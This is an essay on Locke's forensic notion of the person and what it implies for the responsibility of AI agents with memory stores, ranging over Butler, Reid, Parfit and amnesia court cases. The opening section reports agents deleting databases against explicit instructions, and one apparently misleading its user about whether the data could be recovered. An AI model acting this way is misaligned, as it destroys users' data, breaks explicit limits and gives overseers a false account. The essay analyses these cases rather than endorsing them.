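# Locke's forensic person and the responsibility of AI agents that remember

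## What does it mean to ask whether an AI agent is responsible?

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and an act that makes it appropriate to praise or blame the person for it. Philosophers have developed their accounts of it mainly for adult humans. They usually exclude animals and very young children, who can do harm but seem to lack the capacities that blame presupposes. AI agents now raise the question of whether software can be responsible for what it does. An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a language model, that takes actions through other programs over many steps, such as sending emails, editing files or running commands on a database. Some agents also keep records of what they did and consult them days or weeks later. This gives new interest to an idea of the English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704), who held that a person's responsibility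 for a past act depends on being conscious of having done it.

### The bookkeeping case

Suppose a small accounting firm uses an AI agent to keep its clients' books. The firm rents the agent from a software company, which runs it on a language model that a third company trained. On Monday a bookkeeper at the firm asks the agent to tidy a bakery's ledger and tells it to delete nothing. The agent finds two years of invoices that look like duplicates and deletes them. They were not duplicates, and the firm has no backup. At the end of the job the agent writes a note to its memory store, the files where it keeps records between sessions. The note records the date, the client, the deletion and the instruction that forbade it. On Friday the bakery's owner cannot find her invoices. The bookkeeper asks the agent what happened, and it retrieves the note and replies that it deleted the invoices on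 Monday although it had instructions not to.

The case is invented, but similar things have happened. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which makes car rental software, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's database and all its backups. He said that when he asked the agent to explain, it listed the safety rules it had broken (Euronews, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, 2026). Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes an earlier incident, in which an agent wiped a user's database during a freeze on all changes. That agent admitted to ignoring explicit instructions, but it also appeared to mislead the user about whether he could recover the data. An agent's report on its own conduct can therefore be wrong, even when it sounds contrite. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*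 adds that such a statement only reads like a confession, since AI systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation in front of them. This is a fair caution about what the agent understands, but it does not make the statement false, since the PocketOS database had in fact been deleted.

People who ask whether the bookkeeping agent is responsible may be asking different questions. They may want to know who caused the loss. The agent is an obvious candidate because it issued the command, but the firm contributed by giving it access to the ledger and keeping no backup. Knowing who caused a harm does not settle who is morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He may not deserve blame for the explosion, even though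 he caused it.

Who must pay the bakery is a separate question from who is at fault. The firm might refund its client because it had promised to look after her books, even if it did not think itself at fault. A claim can even be enforced against something that no one regards as a moral agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how maritime law allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it if the owners do not come forward to satisfy a claim. Nobody thinks the ship is conscious. The law allows this because the owners are often far away and hard to sue, while the ship is within reach.

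The firm will also want to know how to prevent a repeat. It could start keeping backups or take away the agent's permission to delete files, and both steps would be sensible even if nobody were to blame. So the party that caused the loss, the one morally at fault, the one that has to pay and the one that can prevent a repeat may all be different. Nobody may be morally at fault if no human did anything seriously wrong and the agent is not the sort of thing that can be at fault. Philosophers call this possibility a "responsibility gap".

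### Attributability, answerability and accountability

The moral question divides further. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argues that people work with three distinct conceptions of moral responsibility, named in the title.

An act or attitude is attributable to an agent, in this sense, when it expresses who the agent is. Shoemaker's example is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, even though she judges him to be a worthless human being. She may have no reasons to offer for her care, and it would be pointless to demand any. But her care still reflects on her, and others may think better or worse of her for it.

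An agent is answerable for an action if others can sensibly ask her to justify it and can assess her by her reasons for it. In another of Shoemaker's examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations on every anniversary, although she has hinted for years that she would like something else. Martha is disappointed in him but does not want to punish him. His choice shows how little attention he pays to her wishes, and he owes her an explanation.

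An agent is accountable if others may hold her to account for flouting a demand. For Shoemaker, this means sanctioning her, whether by expressing anger, shaming her publicly or doing something harsher. In the example used here, Martha discovers that a different George has been having several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him.

Smith (2012) rejects this division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, and holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She doubts that the mother's care is without reasons, since a mother who had given up her son at birth would presumably not feel it. She also points out that obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a great deal about how a person acts, yet few people hold the sufferer responsible for it, so expressing something deep about an agent is not enough for responsibility. She then imagines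 that Martha finally loses her temper with George over the carnations. Nothing about George has changed, so it would be odd if he now had a second kind of responsibility. Smith thinks the affairs warrant a harsher response than the flowers only because they are a much graver failing.

The disagreement matters for AI agents because Shoemaker's scheme allows an agent to be responsible in one sense but not another. His later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, connects attributability with an agent's character, answerability with its judgment and accountability with its regard for others, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and an agent may have one of these qualities without the others. For the bookkeeping agent, this raises three separate questions. Did the deletion express a lasting tendency to override instructions, or was it a fluke that would not recur in a hundred similar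 jobs? Did the agent act on a reason that the bookkeeper can ask it to defend? Would anger at the agent, or a penalty, be fitting? For Smith, the agent's responsibility depends only on whether it had reasons that it makes sense to ask it to defend. She adds in a footnote that this demand can make sense even if an agent no longer remembers its reasons, provided that it had them. If she is right, the note in the memory store may matter less to the agent's responsibility than it first appears to.

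### Blame, sanction and corrective feedback

Suppose a human trainee had deleted the invoices. Her employer might resent her for ignoring a plain instruction. His resentment would be blame, a response to the judgment that she is morally responsible for something bad, and he could keep it to himself. He might also withhold her bonus, which would be a sanction, a burden he imposes on her because of what she did. Or he might show her how to archive a file instead of deleting it. That would be corrective feedback, meaning information or training that someone gives after an act to change later conduct.

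These often go together, but not always. A librarian can fine a reader for a late book without thinking badly of him, and a driving instructor can correct a learner without blaming her.

Philosophers dispute how deep the difference goes. In 1930 the philosopher Moritz Schlick wrote that asking who is responsible is just asking whom to punish or reward in order to influence future conduct. On this view, blame and correction have the same purpose, and an AI agent that changed its conduct in response to penalties would seem to be responsible. R. Jay Wallace objects that such a view leaves out the backward-looking attitude toward the wrongdoer that is central to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a concern with good consequences alone could, in exceptional cases, support blaming people known to be innocent.

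In a 1962 essay, P. F. Strawson contrasted resentment and gratitude, which involve a demand for regard from the other person, with an "objective attitude" toward those of whom one cannot reasonably make that demand. Someone who takes this attitude sees the other person as there "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". For Strawson, then, an agent's response to training does not show that blaming it makes sense. Much of the disagreement about AI agents is likely to be about whether Schlick or Strawson is right. Schlick's standard for responsibility is low enough that a well-designed agent might already meet it, but on Strawson's view an agent could learn perfectly from every mistake and still not be blameworthy.

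Corrective feedback can also work through records of acts the recipient never performed. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, suggests that users might add records of undesirable episodes to an agent's memory as a kind of warning, even if the agent did not go through those episodes itself. The accounting firm could copy Monday's note into a second agent's memory store, and that agent might then avoid the mistake even though it had not deleted anything.

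### The parts of an agent and the kinds of memory

What the bookkeeper calls "the agent" has several parts. The model weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training has fixed and that determine how the language model turns incoming text into outgoing text. An instance is one running copy of the model, and a company can run many instances from the same weights at once. The context window is the text an instance can process at one time. Tools are programs the model can call, such as an internet search or, in this case, the ledger software. The memory store is a set of files or a database that sits outside the weights and persists when an instance stops. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, makes the same main division between information in the weights, in the context window, and in external storage, from which the system has to retrieve it.

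On Monday the agent's software starts an instance and places the bookkeeper's instruction and parts of the ledger in its context window. The model generates a delete command, and the ledger tool carries it out. The model then generates the text of the note, and the software saves it. When the job ends, the instance stops and its context window is gone, but the weights are unchanged. On Friday the software starts a new instance with a fresh context window and places the bookkeeper's question in it. A search of the memory store finds the note, the software copies it in beside the question, and the model generates a reply from both. Only the note, the surrounding software and the weights connect Monday's instance with Friday's, and every other instance of the model shares those weights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, accordingly treats what separates one agent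 from another, and under what conditions an agent persists over time, as a hard problem.

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of human memory, and computer scientists have adopted their terms. Episodic memory is memory of particular events the person took part in, such as a trip to Paris. Semantic memory is memory of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Procedural memory is memory of how to do something, such as ride a bicycle.

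The boundaries between kinds of memory are less settled in agents. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) counts stored scripts for routine tasks as procedural memory, whereas *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the term for habits that further training builds into the model. Episodes can also turn into facts. The first paper describes an agent that handles hundreds of customer returns and condenses them into a general rule about who is eligible for a replacement. The bookkeeping agent's software might do the same with Monday's note and keep only the rule "never delete a client's invoices". Friday's instance would then have the lesson without any record of the act that taught it. The rule might be enough to prevent a repeat, but it would not help a bookkeeper who wants to know what happened. Keeping only the rule would also remove the one thing in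 the store that looks like a memory of having done something.

### Why Locke comes up

Locke holds that a being is responsible for a past act only so far as it is conscious of that act as its own. If it cannot be conscious of the act in this way, it is no more responsible for it than for a stranger's act.

Locke's account appeals to people who think about AI agents partly because it does not depend on a body. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke holds that the same consciousness makes the same person "whatever substance made up of", and that one person could continue through a succession of different substances. Most theories of responsibility can assume a single human organism that was there on Monday and is still there on Friday. An AI agent has no such organism, and its Friday instance may run on different machines. But it does have a record of past acts that it can consult,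 and on a quick reading of Locke, this is exactly what responsibility requires.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, read Locke's description of "person" as a "forensick" term to mean that persistence over time makes it possible both to hold someone to account for the past and to treat her as bound by her promises. They do not think today's language models persist in this sense, because billions of short-lived, overlapping instances run on a single unchanging model. They find the question easier for a robot that stores its long-term memory and does all its thinking on its own hardware, which serves no other system and allows no backup. The bookkeeping agent is very unlike that robot, because it shares its weights with unrelated instances and anyone at the firm with access to the memory store can copy the note.

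Memory could matter for a reason that has little to do with Locke. Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are also interested in long-running agents that remember past interactions, but they regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers because doing so is useful. They want an agent to be "addressable", so that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. A stable record might help with that even if the agent had no conscious experience on either day. Locke asks more of a person, who must be a thinking being that "can consider itself as itself" at different times, feels pleasure and pain, and is concerned for its own happiness. The bookkeeping agent can find the note and produce a sentence beginning with "I", but it is much less clear that anything in it takes Monday's deletion to be its own.

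## What did Locke mean by calling "person" a forensic term?

Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning that people use the word to settle who must answer for an act. In his day "forensic" meant belonging to courts of law. He explained the idea in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to the second edition of the *Essay* in 1694. He added it only after his friend William Molyneux encouraged him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*. Most of the chapter is about what makes anything the same thing at two different times. Locke needs to answer this more general question first because he wants to show that the culprit is not simply a particular human body or soul.

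### Man, substance and person

Locke holds that nobody can tell whether something is "the same" without first asking "the same what?" If someone adds a single atom to a lump of matter, it is no longer the same lump. An oak gains and loses matter all its life but remains the same oak, because it is an organised arrangement of parts that share one life. Likewise, a "man" in Locke's usage is a living animal with a human shape, and remains the same man for as long as the same life continues. Locke does not think that reason alone makes something a man. He retells a story about a Brazilian parrot that answered a prince's questions sensibly, and remarks that people who believed the story still called the creature a parrot.

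A "substance" here is whatever does the thinking in a human being. Locke thought it was probably an immaterial soul, but that nobody could be certain. For all anyone knew, a soul might pass from one body to another. Locke had once met a man who believed that his own soul had been the soul of Socrates. He did not try to refute the man, but he thought that someone who was not conscious of anything Socrates did or thought plainly could not be the same person as Socrates.

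In section 9, Locke defines a person as a being that has "reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same being at different times. That ability depends on consciousness. Locke believes that nobody can see, hear or will anything without perceiving that they do so, and that this awareness makes each person a self. Personal identity therefore extends as far back as consciousness does. A woman who is conscious of a past act as her own, in the same way she is conscious of what she is doing now, is the person who did it.

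Locke's best-known example, in section 15, separates the person from the man. The soul of a prince, with its consciousness of the prince's past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Locke thinks everyone can see that he would be the same person as the prince, "accountable only for the prince's actions". But he would be the same man as the cobbler, and the neighbours would take him for the cobbler. If the cobbler had stolen leather the day before, a court that punished this man for the theft would punish the wrong person.

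The case seems less fanciful in context. Boeker (2021), in *Locke on Being Self to My Self*, points out that the section opens with the resurrection, when Locke thought people might have different bodies from the ones they had on earth. She adds a more ordinary case of her own, a patient in an irreversible coma. On Locke's view, the human being is still there but the person is not, and it would be unjust to punish a patient who cannot understand what the punishment is for.

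In the story of the prince, soul and consciousness move together, so the story doesn't show which of them makes someone the same person. Locke separates them in section 23. He imagines two consciousnesses that share one body, one active by day and the other by night, with no access to each other's thoughts. He thinks the day-man and the night-man would be two persons, as distinct as Socrates and Plato. They would still be two, he says, even if a single soul did all the thinking and lost and regained its memories every twelve hours. He also imagines one consciousness that acts in two bodies by turns. This would be one person, just as a man is the same man in two suits of clothes.

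### What makes a person accountable

Locke concludes in section 26 that "person" is a forensic, or legal, term "appropriating actions and their merit". To appropriate an action is to take it as one's own, and its merit is the credit or blame for it. The term therefore applies only to intelligent agents "capable of a law, and happiness, and misery".

Locke does not say what makes an agent capable of a law. Presumably it must be able to understand a rule and act on it. A dog can suffer but cannot understand a statute, so it would not be a person. The condition about happiness and misery would exclude a being that understood every rule but for which nothing could go well or badly. Such a being might break the law, but nothing a judge did to it would be a punishment in Locke's sense.

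Locke derives accountability from consciousness. A being that is conscious of pleasure and pain wants to be happy, so it is concerned for whatever it takes to be itself. It takes the past actions it is conscious of to be its own, on the same ground as its present ones. It is therefore concerned in those past actions too, and others can justly hold it to account for them. If it cannot become conscious of an action, it is no more concerned in that action than if nobody had ever done it.

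Locke takes this literally. If someone loses a little finger and his consciousness goes with it, the finger is the person, and it has to own what the whole body did yesterday. If the rest of the body went on living with a new consciousness of its own, nobody could justly impute yesterday's actions to it. Time makes no difference either. Locke says that if he were conscious of an act from a thousand years ago as his own, he would be as justly accountable for it as for what he did a moment ago.

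### Punishment without consciousness

Locke compares punishing someone for an act of which he cannot be conscious to punishing a man for what his identical twin did without his knowledge, merely because they look alike. In section 26 he imagines a man who suffers now for something he did in an earlier life and could never become conscious of having done. Locke asks how this would differ from being created miserable. The man's suffering would have no connection to anything he could recognise as his own doing.

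The comparison is vivid, but it may not persuade anyone who disagrees. A man who has forgotten committing an assault may be baffled by his punishment, but he could still deserve it if desert depends on what he did and not on how things now look to him. Locke can reply that the person now in the dock did not commit the assault. But that reply relies on his theory of persons, so the comparison illustrates the theory more than it supports it.

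Locke finds some independent support in how courts behave. They do not punish a madman for what he did when sane, or a sane man for what he did when mad, and Locke concludes that they treat the two as different persons. English speakers hint at the same thing when they say that someone is "not himself".

The drunkard is an awkward case for Locke because courts punish people for what they did when drunk, even if they are never afterwards conscious of it. Locke answers in section 22 that courts have to act on evidence. The prosecution can prove that the man committed the act, but he cannot prove that he has no consciousness of it, since anyone could pretend to have forgotten. Locke says that judges who punish him are acting justly, given what they are able to know. This argument does not depend on the drunkard having chosen to drink, because Locke says the same about people who do harm while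 sleepwalking, who made no such choice.

On the "Great Day", the Last Judgement, there will be no such problem of proof, because all secrets will be known. Locke thinks it reasonable to expect that no one will then have to answer for what he knows nothing of, and that each person's conscience will accuse or excuse him. The Last Judgement serves as a court with perfect evidence. This lets Locke say that human judges can be justified in punishing the drunkard even if he really has no consciousness of the act and so does not deserve punishment. A reader who does not share Locke's religion can make the same point with an imaginary judge who reads minds.

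How much this helps the drunkard depends on what Locke means by lacking consciousness. In section 20 he discusses memories lost beyond recovery, and in section 23 he notes that people sometimes recover a memory after twenty years. An act that someone has only temporarily forgotten can therefore still be his. Locke does not say whether God might restore a lost memory before passing sentence, so even a complete blackout might not guarantee an acquittal.

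### Seeming to remember what someone else did

So far the argument assumes that people are conscious only of acts they actually did. In section 13 Locke admits that he cannot prove this. Consciousness of a past act is a present representation of it. Dreams represent things that never happened, and dreamers take them for real. Locke sees nothing in the nature of things to stop one thinking being from representing another's act to itself as its own. Reward or punishment might then go to the wrong being. Locke calls this a "fatal error" and trusts the goodness of God to prevent it.

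The passage is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. Suppose that Smith commits a murder and his consciousness of it passes to Jones. If being conscious of an act is enough to make someone the person who did it, then Jones is now the murderer and deserves to be punished, so God has no error to prevent. Yet Locke clearly thinks there would be an error, which suggests that something other than present consciousness helps determine who did what. His appeal to God is also of little use to a human court, or to anyone dealing with an AI agent whose memory store contains notes copied from another agent.

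### Does consciousness mean memory?

On the standard reading, Locke's "consciousness" of past acts is memory, so a person did a past act if and only if she can remember doing it. Much of the text fits this reading well. In section 24, for example, Locke says that an act he cannot recollect, and so cannot make his own by consciousness, belongs to him no more than if some other being had done it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Atherton argued against the memory reading in 1983 by pointing out that people are often conscious when they are not remembering anything. On her account, a person is a single centre of consciousness that persists through forgetting, much as an animal's life persists through changes in its matter. Kenneth Winkler reads Locke as saying that a person extends to the acts she takes to be her own. He argues that this doesn't let criminals escape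 responsibility by disowning their crimes, because people do not choose what their consciousness presents to them as theirs. Shelley Weinberg thinks Locke's chapter uses "consciousness" to mean both the momentary awareness of oneself as perceiving and an ongoing consciousness that exists as an objective fact, whether or not the person is aware of all of it.

Galen Strawson emphasizes what Locke called "concernment". In *Locke on Personal Identity* (2011), he argues that Locke uses "conscious" in a special sense, in which people can be conscious only of what is their own, including their bodies, experiences and actions, and whatever is their own necessarily concerns them. For example, a person whose hand is cold feels the cold directly and minds it, without relying on memory. Her relation to a past act for which she is responsible is just as immediate. Strawson thinks that Locke's theory of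 identity is primarily a theory of moral and legal responsibility, and that readers are wrong to treat it as a theory about what sort of object a person is.

Strawson's reading also changes what counts as being conscious of the past. A woman may know from her family that she once fell out of a boat but not recall the experience of falling. Philosophers say that she does not remember the fall "from the inside". Locke seems to require memory from the inside when he speaks of repeating the idea of an action with the consciousness one had of it at first. But Strawson (2015), in *'The Secrets of All Hearts'*, notes that people can feel responsible for something they know they did but no longer remember in this way. He suggests that this feeling may itself show that they are still conscious of the act in Locke's sense, a possibility the memory reading rules out.

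The review of Strawson's *Locke on Personal Identity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts much of this but objects that he separates consciousness from memory too sharply. When Locke imagines in section 20 that he has permanently lost the memory of part of his life, he treats this as a loss of consciousness and so a threat to his identity. The objection seems right about that passage. Boeker's reading fits both sides of the text by giving memory a more modest role. Memory provides access to past experiences, and sameness of consciousness unites them with present ones in a single self. Either way, accurate recall would not be enough for Locke. A being that could list everything it had ever done, but to which none of it mattered, would satisfy the memory reading and still lack the concern on which he bases accountability.

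### Butler's charge of circularity

The most famous objection to Locke comes from Joseph Butler, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736). Butler argues that consciousness of personal identity presupposes personal identity and so cannot constitute it, just as knowledge presupposes truth and cannot create it. Suppose Anna seems to remember breaking a vase. If someone else broke it, she does not remember breaking it, however vivid the scene in her mind. She can remember breaking it only if she is the person who broke it, so her memory cannot be what makes her that person. Ayers notes that Leibniz had made much the same point earlier.

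Butler also thinks Locke is wrong about forgetting, because remembering or forgetting an action cannot change whether a living being did it. If consciousness were necessary for identity, he says, a person would have done nothing except what he can remember, "indeed none but what he reflects upon". The last phrase is unfair, since Locke speaks of what a person can be conscious of, not what he has in mind at the moment. The rest of the objection is stronger, and many people would agree with it. It is natural to tell someone with no memory of last night, "You broke the window", and to mean it literally.

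Butler then warns that some of Locke's followers have gone further, holding that consciousness alone makes a person and is never the same at any two moments. If so, Butler says, today's self is only a successor that resembles yesterday's, and it is a fallacy for anyone to charge himself with what he did yesterday. He regards this as absurd, since nobody in his right mind neglects his health because he thinks a different person will be ill tomorrow.

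Strawson thinks that Locke escapes the circle. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains his solution, Locke takes for granted a continuing subject of experience, ordinarily a human being. If we call him John, there is a complete list of things John has done and experienced, and consciousness picks out the part of it for which he is now responsible. This isn't circular, because what makes John the same human being does not depend on what he remembers. The solution also explains the fatal error, since an act that someone else performed was never on John's list. But the reviewer points out that it is hard to reconcile with the prince and the cobbler, where Locke holds the man in the workshop accountable for acts that are on the prince's list and not the cobbler's. Strawson replies that the theory is about actual people, not strange cases of body-swapping. The reviewer is not satisfied, because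 for Locke something similar will happen to all actual people at the resurrection.

### Reid's brave officer

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher who agreed with Butler, added an objection in 1785 that is purely a matter of logic. In *Locke's account of our personal identity*, he describes a boy whose schoolmaster beats him for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be an officer and captures an enemy standard in his first battle. Later in life he becomes a general. When he captured the standard he still remembered the beating. As a general he remembers capturing the standard but has completely lost the memory of the beating. On the memory reading of Locke, this has the following consequences:

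1. The officer remembers the beating, so the officer is the same person as the boy.
2. The general remembers capturing the standard, so the general is the same person as the officer.
3. Identity is transitive, which means that if A is identical to B, and B is identical to C, then A is identical to C. So the general is the same person as the boy.
4. The general cannot remember the beating, so the general is not the same person as the boy.

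Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other because identity is transitive and memory is not. Someone can remember a time when he remembered an earlier time, yet no longer remember the earlier time himself. Identity therefore cannot be the same relation as memory. Reid concludes that Locke has confused a person's identity with the evidence for it. The general's memory of the battle is good evidence that he was there, but it is not what made him present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, Reid held that memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person.

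Reid also considers what Locke's view implies for punishment. Conscious states pass from moment to moment, so if identity consisted in them, he argues, no one would be the same person for two moments together or responsible for anything. He adds that Locke was too good a man to have accepted this consequence if he had noticed it.

Strawson's reading suggests one reply. If "person" is a forensic term, then asking whether the general is the same person as the boy means asking whether he should still answer for the orchard. The officer may have had to answer for the orchard, and the general may have to answer for what the officer did, but it doesn't follow that the general must answer for the orchard, because responsibility, unlike identity, can lapse. This involves no contradiction, since the general is the same human being throughout. The drawback is that a Lockean person is no longer one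 lasting thing. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, almost every human life would contain several persons, since the acts someone is conscious of change over the years.

### Overlapping chains of memory

Other defenders of Locke have kept the idea that a person lasts for a lifetime and changed the role of memory. The simplest change lets memories form a chain. It is then enough for the general to remember a time when he remembered the beating, or to be connected with it through a longer series of such steps. Jonathan Bennett, who prepared a modern version of Reid's text, thinks Locke may have assumed something like this, treating memory as one thing that makes an earlier and a later person the same and leaving the rest to ordinary logic. Step 4 would then fail, since the general's lack of direct memory would not show that he was someone else.

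This restores transitivity, but it weakens the link with desert. The general is now the same person as the boy, but he still has no consciousness of robbing the orchard. Locke thought identity matters to punishment because the person is conscious of the act and concerned in it, and that reason does not apply to the general. A defender of chains has to say either that the general deserves punishment for an act he cannot own, or that being the same person as the culprit does not by itself make someone deserve it.

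The drunkard loses even more, because he is no longer acquitted on the Great Day. Suppose he orders his first drink at eight, hits someone at midnight and wakes up remembering nothing after nine. At midnight he still remembers ordering the drink, and so does the man who wakes up. Both are therefore the same person as the man at the bar, and so they are the same person as each other. By Locke's principle that punishment follows the person, the sober man is now liable for the blow. Almost anyone who blacks out will be in the same position. The day-man and the night-man avoid this result only because Locke stipulates that they have no consciousness in common.

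### Quasi-memory

Chains of memory do not remove the circularity Butler identified, because each link is still a memory of one's own past. In his 1970 paper "Persons and Their Pasts", Sydney Shoemaker (not the Shoemaker who distinguished attributability from accountability) proposed a solution based on quasi-memory, an apparent memory caused in the right way by a past experience, whether or not that experience was the rememberer's own. Ordinary memory is then quasi-memory of one's own past. Because the definition does not specify who had the experience, philosophers can use quasi-memory to explain personal identity without circularity.

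Derek Parfit later imagined surgeons copying some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, so that she seems to remember seeing Venice, although only Paul has been there. If Paul had stolen a purse on that trip, Jane might seem to remember taking it and might even feel ashamed. Few people would think she deserves to be punished, even though her apparent memory of the theft may feel exactly like Paul's. They differ in how they came to have the memory and in what else connects them to the thief.

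A theory that uses quasi-memory therefore needs a further requirement, such as that many mental links hold together or that only one living candidate has them. That requirement will settle much of what Locke relied on consciousness to settle. The sense that "I did this" becomes one clue among others, and someone can have it about an act for which she deserves no reward or punishment. Locke called this kind of case a "fatal error", and the theory can now describe it as an error.

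Strawson doubts that the notion makes sense. He argues that a "stew-pot person", who receives a thousand experiences from a thousand people of different sexes and characters, would be incoherent. That may be true, but it leaves open whether Jane could receive a single memory from Paul, which is all the problem about desert needs.

### Psychological connectedness

Parfit's own account, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes psychological connectedness a matter of degree. A person is connected with a past self by direct links, which include memories, intentions he later carries out, and beliefs, desires and character traits he keeps. There may be many of these links or only a few. Connectedness is not transitive, as Reid's example shows. Parfit therefore defines psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connectedness, where connectedness is strong if there are at least half as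 many links from one day to the next as there are in nearly every actual life. The general is continuous with the boy but may be only weakly connected with him.

Parfit thinks connectedness may affect what people deserve. If a convict is now only weakly connected with himself at the time of the crime, he may deserve less punishment, and if the connections are weak enough, he may deserve none. Parfit compares him to an accomplice, who deserves more or less punishment depending on how far he was involved. Parfit also imagines a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. He suggests that the man may not now deserve to be punished, even though the crime was serious.

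Many people will share this intuition about the old man, and the view has the advantage of explaining it. But identity no longer settles who deserves what. The old man is the same person as the young one on any ordinary way of counting, yet he deserves less punishment. Memory also matters less than it did for Locke, who would hold the old man fully accountable as long as he was conscious of the assault as his own. On Parfit's view, his vivid memory of the assault is one link to the young man, to be weighed against seventy years of change in nearly everything else. Someone who forgot the brawl but remained just as violent might deserve more punishment than the prizewinner who remembers it with shame.

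Parfit holds that a person's existence over time involves nothing beyond a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. Some philosophers have argued that if he is right, nobody can ever deserve punishment for a past crime, because desert would require a deeper fact that makes the criminal and the convict the same person. Parfit thought that both accepting and rejecting this conclusion were defensible. Butler regarded a similar conclusion as absurd, namely that nobody can charge his present self with what he did yesterday.

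## Can people be blamed for acts they do not remember?

Amnesia is a loss of memory beyond ordinary forgetting, often after an injury or illness affecting the brain. A person with retrograde amnesia loses memories from before its onset, while one with anterograde amnesia has trouble forming new ones. Someone with amnesia may be unable to remember a serious wrong that she committed. If Locke is right, nobody can justly hold her responsible for it unless she could become conscious of it again.

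Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian, injures his own head in the crash and never remembers it. His amnesia cannot change whether he did it, as Butler said of forgetting in general, but it might affect whether he deserves blame now, whether he could understand a punishment, or whether he can answer the charge in court. Locke could reply that the driver is the same man who hit the pedestrian but not the same person, but the amnesia alone gives no reason to think that what someone deserves depends on being the same person. American judges have had to decide how memory loss affects a defendant's trial and a prisoner's punishment. Philosophers still dispute whether it affects what someone deserves.

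### Answering a charge

On the evening of 2 October 1964, two men robbed Gerald Fells at gunpoint in Washington and drove off in his yellow Mustang. About twenty minutes later, two men held up a pharmacy and took more than $400 and some drugs. The police spotted the Mustang and chased it until it ran off the road and hit a tree. One of the two men inside was dead. The other, Robert Wilson, had a fractured skull and was unconscious for three weeks. He never remembered anything that happened between the afternoon of the robberies and the day he woke up.

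In *Wilson v. United States* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether it was fair to try a man who could remember none of the events in the indictment. A judge sitting without a jury had convicted Wilson, and he appealed. The prosecution conceded that his amnesia was genuine and permanent, and his mind was otherwise normal. Locke had excused judges who punish the forgetful drunkard on the ground that they cannot tell real forgetting from pretence, but the concession made that excuse unavailable here.

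The judges disagreed about whether Wilson could defend himself, but they did not treat his amnesia as a reason to think he was not responsible for the robberies. Judge Leventhal noted that nobody had suggested Wilson lacked responsibility when he acted. Judge Fahy, who dissented because he thought the trial unfair, agreed that the injuries would not relieve Wilson of responsibility if a fair trial were possible.

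Under American law a defendant must be able to consult his lawyer with a reasonable degree of rational understanding, and must understand the proceedings against him. Judge Wright, who wrote the main opinion, held that amnesia does not automatically make a defendant unfit for trial but can make a particular trial unfair. He sent the case back and told the trial judge to consider the following:

1. how far the amnesia affected Wilson's ability to consult and assist his lawyer;
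2. how far it affected his ability to testify in his own defence;
3. how far the defence could reconstruct the evidence from other sources, including evidence for any reasonably possible alibi;
4. how far the government helped with that reconstruction;
5. how strong the prosecution's case was;
6. anything else that bore on whether the trial was fair.

Wright added that if there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have established an alibi or another defence with his memory intact, the judge should presume that he would have done so. The government could retry him if the first trial had been unfair, but the court would dismiss the charges if a second trial could not overcome the unfairness.

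Leventhal would have upheld the conviction. He accepted that if Wilson had remembered the evening, he might have testified that his dead companion had forced him to take part, but he saw no reasonable possibility that Wilson had lost a real defence. He compared Wilson to a man who had been too drunk to remember anything afterwards, and thought the law could rightly hold either man to account if the evidence was clear.

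Fahy thought Wilson was worse off than someone who has forgotten a particular day. An ordinary defendant may not recall where he was on a given Tuesday, but he can still be sure that he has never sold drugs. Wilson could not rule out having been anywhere or done anything during the missing weeks. Fahy compared trying him to trying a man in his absence. He also doubted that another hearing would help, because Wilson would be no more able to assist his lawyer there than at the trial.

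Fahy makes a strong argument about fairness, but it would apply equally to an innocent man. If Wilson had been a hitchhiker whom the real robber picked up after leaving the pharmacy, he would have had the same trouble defending himself. The trouble comes from his having lost evidence that only he could have given, not from his being a different person from the robber. A court can worry about that loss without doubting that Wilson deserves to be punished if he was the robber.

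Later courts have also declined to make amnesia a bar to trial. In *United States v. Swanson* (1978), another federal appeals court observed that every court to consider the problem had refused to treat amnesia in itself as incompetence. *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial* explains that the Seventh Circuit has its own list of factors and did not adopt Wright's procedure of assessing the defendant both before and after the trial. One of its factors is whether the amnesia is temporary, which makes sense if the problem is missing evidence, since a court might wait for the defendant's memory to return.

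### Understanding a punishment

Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985, and a court sentenced him to death. Three decades later, still on death row, he had a series of strokes and developed vascular dementia. He said he could no longer remember the killing. One psychologist reported that he could discuss his case accurately and seemed to understand his legal situation, but another found that he knew what an execution was and did not understand why Alabama was trying to execute him.

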